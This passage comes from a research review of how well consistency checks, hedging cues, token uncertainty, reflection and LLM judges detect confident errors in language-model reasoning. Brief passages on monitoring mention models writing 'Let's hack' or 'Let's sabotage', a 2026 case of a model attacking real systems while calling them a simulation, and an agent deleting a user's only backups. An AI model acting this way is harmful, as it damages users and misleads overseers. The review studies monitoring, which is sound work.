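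Recent measurements are close to the second column. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 questions about finance. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it or reordering the options, and made three versions of each kind. They scored agreement among the answers to the original and its three versions from 0 to 1. Of 2,014 errors, 1,213 (60%) scored at least 0.8, so a filter that rejected answers with lower scores would catch 40% of errors. Of the answers it passed, 5.8% would be wrong, compared with 8.7% of all answers. A filter that required perfect agreement would still pass 58% of the errors.

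These percentages are less certain than they would be if the 23,170 observations were independent. The observations came from only 800 questions, so one repeated mistake can count many times. Each score also uses only four answers, which are more likely to all agree than ten or fifteen would be. However, many of the errors persisted when the wording or language changed, which plain resampling doesn't test.

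In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt five times on four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The prompts covered school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and formatting instructions. When the five answers disagreed, the majority answer was wrong 61.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% when they agreed. Agreement was therefore good evidence that an answer was correct, but all five answers agreed in 40 of the 101 errors, so checking for disagreement could catch at most 60% of the errors. Arana and colleagues state that their signal cannot detect the unanimous errors "by design".

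On harder questions, agreement among a model's answers is much weaker evidence that they are correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected for a graduate course, with fifty samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, at least 80% of gpt-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate. The course data didn't include the exact model versions, but when Ding reran 48 of the questions with known versions, the larger model was again more consistent and no more accurate.

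Reasoning seems to push models towards the second column of the table. Althoubi compared Qwen3 models with their thinking mode on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged, and calculated how likely two wrong answers to the same problem were to match:

C = Σ n(a) × (n(a) − 1) / (n × (n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong samples, and n(a) is the number with the wrong answer a. If six samples are wrong, four with the answer 12 and two with the answer 15, C is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or 0.47. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, switching thinking on raised the average C of the 8-billion-parameter model from 0.38 to 0.51. C rose in all ten comparisons, across five sets of problems and two model sizes.

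Thinking also made errors much rarer. The same model had at least two wrong samples on 117 of the 500 problems without thinking and on 25 with it. For majority voting, the drop in errors and the drop in disagreement roughly cancelled out. A monitor has fewer errors to find, but they are harder to detect because the samples disagree less.

### What happens to other detectors

The ceiling applies to monitors that score disagreement. A detector that reads a single answer might still catch a stable error, so Tan and colleagues tested four types of detector on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters:

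- token probability, averaged over the answer
- self-assessment, in which the model reads its own answer and the score is the probability it gives to "True"
- semantic entropy
- probes on the model's internal activity.

The errors were all self-consistent in one test set and all varied in another, with the same numbers of right and wrong answers in each. The table shows AUROC averaged over the four models and two sets of questions, with the range in brackets.

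| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 (0.65–0.86) | 0.56 (0.46–0.63) | 0.19 |
| Self-assessment | 0.79 (0.67–0.85) | 0.66 (0.53–0.75) | 0.12 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 (0.82–0.92) | 0.46 (0.36–0.54) | 0.42 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.89 (0.86–0.92) | 0.75 (0.69–0.79) | 0.14 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.91 (0.86–0.96) | 0.81 (0.75–0.86) | 0.10 |

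Semantic entropy has by far the largest drop, but the design of the test explains much of it. Tan's team selected self-consistent errors on which fifteen samples had agreed, then scored semantic entropy with ten samples at the same temperature, so nearly all of these errors were bound to score about 0. The team did not select the correct answers for agreement, so some of them varied across samples and looked more suspicious than the errors.

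If every error scores 0, it ties with each unanimous right answer, which counts as half, and scores below all the others. AUROC is then u / 2, where u is the share of right answers that are unanimous. With u = 0.9, as in the example above, AUROC is 0.45, which is below the 0.5 expected from guessing and close to the average in the table. The selection also inflates semantic entropy's AUROC in the other test set, where every error had at least one sample that gave a different answer.

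The drops for the other detectors are more informative because these detectors don't compare samples. Token probability is a partial exception, because a model repeats an answer in every sample when it gives that answer a high probability. Choosing errors that repeat therefore also favours errors with high token probabilities. Reasoning may even make token probability misleading. In one of Althoubi's comparisons, answers with higher probabilities were more likely to be correct when thinking was off, but less likely when it was on.

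Self-assessment and probes are not directly tied to how the errors were selected, but both still got worse. When a model repeats a mistake, it is more likely to endorse that mistake on review, and its internal activity looks more like the activity behind a right answer. The probes still scored well above 0.5, so the activity contains some sign of the error that repeated answers don't show. The test favored the probes, though, because the researchers trained a separate one for each type of error. An operator who trains one probe on all the errors they happen to find would have fewer stable errors to train it on.

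### When agreement is evidence of truth

In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), the philosopher C. I. Lewis imagined several unreliable witnesses who tell the same detailed story without having spoken to one another. None of them deserves much trust alone, but their agreement makes the story very probable, because they are unlikely to have all invented the same details.

The argument depends on two conditions, and a simple formula shows what each contributes. Suppose a witness gives a certain report with probability a if it is true and b if it is false. After n independent witnesses have given the same report,

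odds that it is true = prior odds × (a / b)ⁿ

Take five witnesses, even prior odds, a = 0.6 and b = 0.3.

- If they are independent, the odds rise to 2⁵, or 32 to 1, a probability of 97%.
- If four of them merely repeat the first, there is really one report. The odds are 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.
- If they are independent but each would give the report as readily when it is false, a / b is 1. The odds stay even, however many witnesses agree.

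Laurence BonJour disputed the need for the second condition. In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), he argued that agreement among independent witnesses could support their story even if none had any credibility to begin with. Erik Olsson rejects this in *Against Coherence* (2005) because, as the last case showed, agreement among reports adds no support when each report carries no weight on its own. BonJour's view keeps some appeal because a listener is often unsure whether the witnesses are reliable, and their agreement is a reason to think they are. But that works only if the listener already thinks they might be reliable, which means giving them a small amount of credibility.

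Agreement isn't a general measure of truth even when both conditions are met. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that no measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true, even when other relevant factors are equal. Olsson also proved this.

Repeated samples from one model often meet the condition of credibility, since most models are right more often than chance on most questions, but they fail the condition of independence. With a fixed model and prompt, each sample is a separate random draw, so the samples are independent evidence of what the model tends to answer, but not about the world, because they all come from the same weights and training data. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a similar case, in which a man buys several copies of the morning paper to check that its report is true.

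Ding notes that samples can share a memorised shortcut, a common misconception, or a preference for options in a certain position. This preference has nothing to do with the subject of the question. When Ding shuffled the options in GPQA, part of the models' agreement turned out to depend on the options' position.

### The same pattern in people

People also seem to judge their answers by how well their own thoughts agree. *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) proposes that someone choosing between two answers brings to mind perhaps seven considerations and picks the answer that most of them support. Their confidence depends on how large that majority is. They take this confidence as a sign that the answer is correct, but it tracks how likely they would be to choose the same answer again.

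Suppose 70% of the considerations that a question brings to mind favour one answer. A person who samples seven of them will choose that answer 87% of the time, usually with some confidence, whether it is right or wrong.

The model predicts that confidence will mislead people on questions that most of them get wrong. In one experiment, 41 people answered 105 general-knowledge questions, many of them chosen because they tend to mislead people. The average correlation between a person's confidence and accuracy was +0.47 on questions that most people got right and −0.24 on questions that most people got wrong. On the second group, people were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

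The same reversal appeared within individuals. People judged five times which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. They were more confident when right on the pairs they usually got right, but more confident when wrong on the pairs they usually got wrong. In another comparison, people's average confidence in their answers to general-knowledge questions was 12.4 percentage points higher than their accuracy, but 12.8 points lower than the rate at which they gave the same answer the second time.

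Koriat concludes that confidence is normally a good guide to accuracy only because the answers people consistently favour are usually correct. The same reasoning applies to semantic entropy. An operator who validates it on questions the model mostly gets right will find that agreement between answers predicts correctness, but that result won't hold for topics where the model's usual answer is wrong.

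### Comparing the reasoning as well as the answers

One possible fix is to compare the reasoning behind the answers too. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to name the city where a company founded by Robert Smith has its headquarters. In three of four runs, the model answered New York, but it reached that answer through different companies, including Smith Barney and the advertising firm Ogilvy. Comparing the reasoning shows that the agreement was partly luck.

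Their method, RACE, starts from a greedy answer and five sampled ones. A small model first condenses each trace to the steps that lead to the answer. RACE then adds up four scores, where a higher total means a more suspect answer:

- how often the steps of the main trace contradict the sampled traces
- how much the answers differ, using a refined form of semantic entropy
- how poorly the main trace predicts the sampled answers
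- what share of the names in the full trace disappear from the condensed version, as a sign of speculation.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, RACE had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.81 across seven reasoning models. The refined entropy score alone had 0.74 to 0.78. The contradiction score contributed most, and removing it lowered the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03 in the five models tested this way. The speculation score alone was little better than guessing. Comparing the full traces without condensing them also worked badly. Plain semantic entropy beat RACE for one model on another set of questions.

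Wang and colleagues don't report results for unanimous answers alone, so the size of the gain on stable errors is unknown. The formula behind their method suggests where it must come from:

H(R, A | Q) = H(R | Q) + H(A | Q) − I(R, A | Q)

The left side is the total uncertainty about the reasoning R and the answer A, given the question Q. The last term is the information that reasoning and answer share. When the answers are unanimous, H(A | Q) is 0. The shared information can't exceed the uncertainty in the answers, so it is also 0, and only H(R | Q), the variation in the reasoning, remains.

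Comparing traces can therefore raise the recall ceiling for errors that the model reaches by different routes, but it can't help when the model takes the same route every time. In the remainder calculation from the first section, if a model gave 29 as the remainder of 1024 divided by 33 on every run and then multiplied correctly, its traces would match as well as its answers.

### Asking logically linked questions

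Another approach is to change the question so that a consistent mistake produces a contradiction. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions in separate conversations, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" They removed pairs where the same answer could be correct for both questions. In the remaining 4,834 pairs, a model that gives the same answer twice must be wrong once.

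One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. In the trace shown, it argued that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In the trace shown for that question, it correctly placed the two on different continents but then claimed that "south of" has no meaningful sense over such a distance. Each argument reads coherently on its own, but the model applied different standards to the same comparison.

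To separate a systematic pattern from random slips, Arcuschin and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and counted a pair only if it met three conditions:

1. Accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Across all questions of that kind, the model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
3. The question it did worse on was the one whose right answer went against that lean.

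| Model | Pairs that met all three conditions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking for up to 1,024 tokens | 0.04% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the rates were already close to zero in the best of them. The researchers drew more samples from the eight models with the lowest rates as a check, and on average 76% of the pairs still met the conditions. The rates measure how often one kind of contradiction occurs among all pairs, and don't show what share of a model's stable errors the method would find.

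Ordinary resampling would have revealed some of these contradictions. The answers about the salt flat split 126 to 74, which gives an entropy of about 0.66 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two options. Asking the reversed question helps most when a model answers no to both questions on every run. Semantic entropy would then be 0 for each question, and the contradiction would appear only when someone compared the two answers. The comparison would show that one answer was wrong, but an operator would still have to find out which.

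Reversing the question exposes a preference for yes or no, or a standard that shifts with the wording, but not a false belief that the model applies consistently. A model that believed the Salar de Arizaro was in Spain would say, consistently but wrongly, that the river was south of the salt flat and that the salt flat was not south of the river.

A linked question is more likely to expose such a belief if it depends on something else the model has learned. The same model might list the Salar de Arizaro if asked in a new conversation to name the salt flats of north-western Argentina. If asked separately for 31 × 33, the model that gave 29 as the remainder might answer 1023, which rules out 29. In both cases, the monitor depends on a person or another model to work out which facts the mistaken answer would contradict.

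## Monitors that look for hedging and backtracking

Comparing answers takes several runs, which isn't always practical. Another kind of monitor looks for signs of doubt in a single run. It may count words that express doubt in the reasoning trace, ask the model for its confidence as a percentage, read the token probabilities, or check whether the model goes back and corrects itself. Each of these signals predicts errors to some extent. But most studies measure how well the signals predict errors overall, and coherent errors by definition show little visible doubt.

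### Doubtful words in the trace

In *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025) tested whether hedging predicts error in DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two reasoning models with fully visible traces. The models solved about 70% of 4,428 mathematics problems from Omni-MATH, but only about 9% of 2,088 very hard questions in many subjects from Humanity's Last Exam.

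The hedging rate of a trace was the share of its sentences that contained an expression such as "might", "perhaps" or "it seems that". Higher rates were weakly associated with lower accuracy. On the mathematics problems, the correlation was −0.24 for R1 and −0.14 for Claude. On the exam, it was −0.10 for R1 and −0.04 for Claude, and the last figure was not statistically significant. Even a correlation of −0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in correctness. The correlations may be weak partly because the word list includes "should", "would" and "quite", which often express no doubt.

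A few particular words predicted errors better. R1 solved 72.5% of the mathematics problems overall, but only about 30% of those where its trace contained "guess" and about 37% of those where it contained "stuck". Vanhoyweghen and colleagues tried marking an answer wrong if its trace contained any of the five words most strongly associated with errors. This rule's Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect verdicts, was 0.305 on the mathematics problems and 0.215 on the exam. If half the answers were wrong, a score of 0.305 could mean flagging about 65% of the wrong answers and about 35% of the right ones.

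The researchers found no comparable words that signal a correct answer. Only "so" was associated with higher accuracy for both models on both sets, and they attribute this to chance. A word that expresses doubt is therefore some evidence of an error, but the absence of such words is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

Hedging and backtracking words may also reflect how hard a question is for the model rather than whether a particular answer is wrong. The median hedging rate was about 10% on the mathematics problems and 20% on the exam. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty could explain their correlations. If it does, a monitor that looks for these words should do worst on questions that seem easy but have a popular wrong answer.

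*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) also found that incorrect reasoning contained more tentative words, such as "might" and "could", and more phrases like "I think". It concludes that confident wording is a reliable sign of mathematical accuracy. That doesn't follow from a difference in averages, because wrong answers can contain more hedging on average even if a large minority of them contain none.

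### Stated confidence and longer reasoning

An operator can also ask the model how sure it is. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues asked for a confidence percentage with every answer, and on the exam the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy averaged 78 percentage points for R1 and 85 for Claude. Flagging answers below a confidence threshold scored 0.085 on the exam and 0.065 on the mathematics problems, well below the five-word rule.

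In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) investigated where such percentages come from. They gave 270 questions, mostly factual or mathematical, to a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and controlled how long it reasoned. If the model stopped before reaching the set length, the software added "Wait," and made it continue. The table shows how well the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC. The last column gives semantic entropy for comparison, computed from ten short answers that together used about as many tokens as the longer reasoning.

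| Questions | Confidence, no reasoning | Confidence, about 200 tokens of reasoning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Factual | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Mathematical | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

With budgets of up to 500 tokens, the figure for all questions reached 0.80. More correct answers can't explain the gain on factual questions, because accuracy there rose only from 51% to 53%.

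Podolak and Verma then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the traces and estimate which answer R1 would give. When the traces were about 3,400 tokens long, GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty predicted R1's errors almost as well as R1's own stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.85. They conclude that R1's stated confidence mostly summarises the alternatives that came up during its reasoning, and that R1 has no other direct access to its uncertainty.

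The first conclusion fits the evidence, but the second goes too far. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.57, so they often ranked questions differently, and R1's percentage could contain information that the reader didn't have. If the first conclusion is right, stated confidence should stay high whenever the trace considers only one answer. Traces with coherent errors usually do consider only one answer, but Podolak and Verma did not test such errors separately.

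Longer reasoning may improve a model's confidence estimates or inflate them, depending partly on what one measures. In this experiment, it helped confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. Average confidence stayed at about 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones, which is still far too high. Althoubi cites earlier studies in which reasoning made models more confident in their errors. Both findings could be true if reasoning lowers confidence when it brings up a rival answer and raises it when it doesn't. Longer reasoning alone clearly doesn't prevent overconfidence, since Claude could use up to 100,000 thinking tokens per question on Humanity's Last Exam and was still extremely overconfident.

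Confidence may also follow superficial features of the text. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) scores words in the reasoning traces of the model Nemotron by their link with confidence and, separately, with accuracy. The word "final" scores 2.00 for confidence but 0.31 for accuracy, and "answer" scores 1.46 for confidence and −0.08 for accuracy.

### Uncertainty in the token probabilities

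Token probabilities can reveal uncertainty that doesn't appear in the text. A trace may give Sydney as the capital of Australia without hedging, even though "Canberra" was nearly as probable at that point.

In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) treated this uncertainty as a curve over the length of the trace. They recorded its average near the start, in the middle and near the end, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. In correct traces, uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly. On school mathematics, a classifier using these features had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.81 across five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For the best of these models, the first 300 tokens were enough to reach 0.80. Results on short logic puzzles varied much more, from 0.52 to 0.80.

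A model's uncertainty can fall steadily as it reasons toward a wrong answer. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, Zhao (2026) compared traces in which uncertainty fell at every step with traces in which it rose at least once. On 500 competition problems, 63.7% of the first group and 30.4% of the second were correct, so 36% of the traces with steadily falling uncertainty still ended in a wrong answer. Zhao also found that token probabilities became a less accurate guide to correctness at later steps.

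### Committed failure and persistent uncertainty

Thoria and colleagues asked when in a trace uncertainty is most informative. They used five measures at each token. The table shows their values for two invented positions where the model has three candidates for the next token.

| Measure | Definition | Probabilities 0.45, 0.42, 0.13 | Probabilities 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Spread of the probabilities | 0.99 | 0.11 |
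| Margin | Gap between the top two | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Negative log-likelihood | −ln of the top probability | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Nucleus | Candidates needed to reach 90% | 3 | 1 |
| Near-tie | Share of candidates at least 90% as probable as the top one | 2/3 | 1/3 |

For each trace, they took the average and maximum of every measure over the first T tokens, which gave ten numbers. They used these numbers in a logistic regression to predict whether the final answer was wrong. They repeated this with T set to 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, and with the whole trace. Traces with wrong answers tend to be longer, so they also removed any text after the final answer to keep length from distorting the comparison.

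They scored the predictions by PR-AUC, which averages precision (the share of alarms that are real errors) over all levels of recall. A score of 1 is perfect, and guessing scores about the same as the error rate, or 0.2 if 20% of answers are wrong. The quantity of interest is the difference

Δ(T) = PR-AUC(first T tokens) − PR-AUC(whole trace)

In committed failure, the score rises as the window grows, peaks and then falls, so Δ is positive at the peak. Thoria and colleagues call this peak the commitment point and interpret it as the place where the model settles on a path. In persistent uncertainty, the model never settles, so each additional stretch of text adds information and no early window scores higher than the whole trace.

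Gemma4-31B is a clear example of committed failure on programming problems, where the score fell from 0.43 after 256 tokens to 0.37 for the whole trace. Llama 3.1 8B shows the opposite pattern on competition mathematics, where the score rose from 0.76 after 128 tokens to 0.82 for the whole trace.

Averaging entropy over a whole trace can hide an early signal. Suppose entropy averages 0.9 over the first 256 tokens of wrong traces and 0.5 over the first 256 tokens of right ones, then 0.3 in both for the remaining 1,792 tokens. The gap between wrong and right traces is 0.4 in the early window but only 0.05 over the whole trace (0.375 versus 0.325), because seven eighths of the tokens come after the model has settled on an answer.

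Errors that look confident throughout may still be detectable, because a committed failure can leave measurable uncertainty near the start. A monitor can look for this by scoring the opening separately. Grünefeld and colleagues' result at 300 tokens also suggests that the opening contains much of the useful information.

The headline result is weaker than it looks. Thoria and colleagues tested 23 configurations, most of them one model on one set of questions, and report that 20 fit their predictions. All 14 configurations they labelled committed had a positive Δ, but a positive Δ was required for the label, so it can't also confirm the theory. Trying six windows also gave each configuration several chances to beat the whole trace by luck. Of the nine configurations labelled persistent, six fit and three didn't, because their Δ was just above zero. The count also includes one model's results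 on one dataset four times, split by difficulty. Without that split, 17 of 20 fit.

The average gain from using the early window in committed configurations was only 0.013 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.020). Only a few individual configurations, including the Gemma example, had intervals that excluded zero. The evidence that early text is about as informative as the whole trace is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is more informative.

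Thoria and colleagues also compared their signal, token uncertainty from one run, with agreement among fifteen runs, using three models on difficult science questions. Token uncertainty had a PR-AUC of about 0.42, and agreement had about 0.78. Combining them raised PR-AUC by 0.026 to 0.045 over agreement alone across the three models, but the gain was not statistically significant for any one of them.

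Token uncertainty also helped find errors that survive a majority vote. The vote failed on 20 of 196 questions for Gemma4-31B, and none of the 20 was among the 30% of questions with the lowest token uncertainty. If uncertainty had been unrelated to these failures, about six of them would have been in that group. But token uncertainty is a coarse filter, because catching all 20 meant checking the other 70% of the questions. The filter also caught only 65% of the failures when the researchers did not remove the text after the answer.

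Two practical limits remain. First, the commitment point varied from 128 to 1,024 tokens, and finding it requires a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Second, the researchers could get probabilities for only the top 20 tokens from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none from Claude models.

### Reflection that confirms the first answer

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me check" and go back over their work. A monitor might treat this as a sign of either trouble or care. Both interpretations assume that the checking affects the answer.

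In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often reflection changes a model's answer. They collected 3,427 traces on mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models, which ranged from 7 to 685 billion parameters. Another model marked every line that proposed an answer, and human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of these marks. The researchers treated the text between one proposed answer and the next as a reflection, then checked whether the answer had changed.

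More than 90% of reflections kept the same answer or moved from one correct answer to another. In most cases, fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first proposed answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 90% figure partly reflects how often the first answer was already right, since a correct answer needs no correction. A better measure of self-correction is the chance that the next proposed answer is right when the current one is wrong. That chance was only about 4% to 6% in two models that Kang and colleagues trained on reasoning traces. It was no higher when the traces contained successful corrections than when they contained only confirmations.

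These results cover only what happens after the model has proposed an answer. A model may still abandon a bad method earlier, which would not count as a reflection in the study. But the results do show that a second look near the end of a trace is poor evidence that the model has tested its answer. If the model began with a coherent error, it will probably confirm that error when it checks.

Kang and colleagues found more reflections on easy problems than on hard ones, so a monitor that counts reflections as signs of trouble would raise many of its alarms on problems that the models usually solve.

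### Correcting other people's errors

A model may fail to fix an error because it doesn't know better, or because it doesn't use what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by placing the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. For example, the false line might be that 1 + 1 is 3. Tsui then measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer, and defined the blind spot as

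Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

If a model recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge to correct it. Tsui attributes the problem to training data. In five common datasets for ordinary chat models, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that introduce a correction, whereas typical examples written by reasoning models contain dozens. Training a model on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

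But Tsui inserted these mistakes, and a model may easily recognise an error it would not have made. When Tsui took errors models had made naturally and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the relevant knowledge or because they believed the false claim wherever it appeared.

This difference helps explain two apparent conflicts. "Wait" worked well here, but it did not help models recover from their own bad openings in *Well Begun, Half Done*. Training on corrections helped Tsui's models but not those of Kang and colleagues. In both pairs, the remedy worked on inserted errors but failed on errors that models had made themselves. The models and tasks also differed, so this explanation needs a direct test. The figures on models' own errors are the relevant ones for coherent mistakes, and they suggest that asking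 the model to look again will usually not be enough.

### Alarms on healthy deliberation

A monitor that treats doubt as a warning sign can also flag good reasoning. In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave six open models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a line of metadata naming the wrong option. Another language model then checked each trace for misbehaviour, such as copying the hint.

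In one example, a line of code attached to a chemistry question implied that the answer was C. The model wrote that the problem was getting complicated, worked through possible reactions and chose B. The monitor flagged the trace for "a lot of circular thinking without logic". In another example, the model found that the metadata contradicted its analysis, considered whether the metadata might be wrong and kept its answer. The monitor reported that the model had relied on the metadata, and counted the model's hesitation as further evidence of this.

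To measure such false alarms, Yang and colleagues multiplied the share of traces that the monitor flagged by the share in which the model resisted the hint. The average result ranged from 31% to 59% across models. Multiplying the rates assumes that they are independent, so the result is an estimate rather than a direct count. If the monitor flags 70% of traces and the model resists in 80%, the product is 56%, but the true overlap could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. A model can also resist the hint and still give a wrong answer.

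They also report that more accurate models triggered more of these alarms. This is partly because the measure multiplies two numbers, one of which is the rate at which a model resists hints, and more accurate models resist them more often. The examples are better evidence of the fault than the averages. They show a monitor treating open discussion of a misleading hint as a sign of misbehavior, when a model that silently followed the hint would have given the monitor less to flag.

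The choice of monitor makes a large difference. With the same instructions, GPT-4o-mini raised the most false alarms, while GPT-5-nano raised few but missed more misbehaviour.

### Which signals miss coherent errors systematically

A monitor that looks only for hedging and backtracking can't flag a trace that contains neither. The studies above report averages over all errors, so they don't show how many errors occur in such traces. Token probabilities can still indicate uncertainty when a trace is worded confidently.

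The most direct tests come from Tan and colleagues' work on self-consistent errors and from Simhi and colleagues' *HACK*.

| Signal | Direct test on repeated or highly certain errors | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful words | None in these studies | A miss whenever the words are absent; how often is unknown |
| Stated confidence | Only of a close relative, self-assessment, which did worse on self-consistent errors than on varying ones | A systematic weakness, but some signal remains |
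| Token uncertainty | Token probability did worse on self-consistent errors, and some errors in *HACK* came with high token probabilities | A systematic weakness, strongest when the monitor averages over the whole answer |
| Backtracking | None in these studies | Probably a systematic miss, inferred from how rarely reflection repairs a wrong answer |

The two direct tests used short answers without long reasoning, and Tan's team averaged token probability over the whole answer. Neither therefore shows whether an early window in a long trace would reveal a self-consistent error. Thoria and colleagues come closest to testing this, but they classified whole configurations, rather than individual errors, as committed or persistent.

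One experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would sample a reasoning model many times on each question and select the questions where it gives the same wrong answer every time. They would then compare those traces with traces from equally difficult questions that it always answers correctly, looking at hedging words, stated confidence, token uncertainty early in the trace, and corrections. Any difference would be a usable warning sign, because neither agreement between runs nor question difficulty could explain it.

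## Monitors that read and judge the reasoning

A monitor can count words that express doubt or read token probabilities without following the argument. A more direct approach is to have a second language model, the judge, look for errors in the trace. The judge receives the task, the trace and instructions on what to look for, and returns a verdict, usually with a reason and sometimes with the number of the faulty step. It could in principle catch a coherent error that shows no sign of doubt, because it can check each line against its own knowledge. For example, it could divide 1024 by 33 itself to check the remainder calculation from the first section.

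Such judges are already widely used. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) reports that AI companies, outside organisations and governments all use models as monitors. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say it is common for a language model to review an agent's actions, its reasoning or both.

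### Looking for intent and looking for errors

Most work on overseeing agents concerns intent. Korbak and colleagues propose reading traces for signs that a model intends to misbehave. These signs have often been easy to spot because models wrote lines such as "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage". Finding false steps in the reasoning is a different task, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes separately from unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things that monitoring should detect.

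Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space, and the agent deletes a folder that holds the only copy of the user's backups. The table shows how two monitors should respond to two possible traces.

| Line in the trace | Monitor for intent | Monitor for false steps |
|---|---|---|
| "These are the backups, but deleting them will finish the task" | Flag | Pass, since the line is true |
| "These are temporary files, so I can delete them" | Pass | Flag, since the line is false |

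In the second row, the monitor for intent works as intended but does not prevent the loss of the backups. A high detection rate for misconduct is therefore weak evidence that a monitor will catch sincere errors. Detecting false steps is also harder, because the monitor may have to open the folder to find out what the files are. In the 2026 case where a model attacked real systems while calling them a simulation, a monitor also accepted the model's reasoning.

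Evaluations of monitors mostly measure the first job. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presents 13 evaluations, many of which test whether a monitor can detect cheating, bias or flattery. One group covers ordinary problem-solving, but it tests whether the monitor can identify how a model reached its solution, such as which theorem it used. A monitor could do well on this without noticing that the model had misapplied the theorem.

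### Eight judges and 79 physics questions

Yeadon and colleagues tested the second job on the 237 physics solutions described in the first section. They selected the 79 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam that needed several steps of reasoning and had one exact answer. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered all 79 in numbered steps. The researchers inserted no errors, so the models made every mistake themselves.

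Each solution received two labels, one for whether the final answer was right and one for the first false step. A step counted as false even if the model later repaired it or the answer didn't depend on it, but trying a method and dropping it did not count. Physicists labelled 174 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 debated all 237. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

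In the solutions that both had labelled, the physicists and the models agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the answer was right and 79.3% of the time on whether there was any error. When both named a faulty step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time, though chance would give about 15%. Even experts often can't agree on where an argument first goes wrong, which limits how accurately anyone can score a monitor on this task.

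Eight models then acted as monitors, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had also written a third of the solutions. The table shows how the monitors did when they saw only the question and the solution. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty solutions that a monitor flags and the share of sound ones that it passes, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Monitor | Recall | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
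|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97% | 92% | 0.525 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 62% | 0.528 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34% | 26% | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 46% | 0.595 |
| Grok 4.3 | 43% | 16% | 0.632 |
| Kimi K3 | 39% | 10% | 0.644 |
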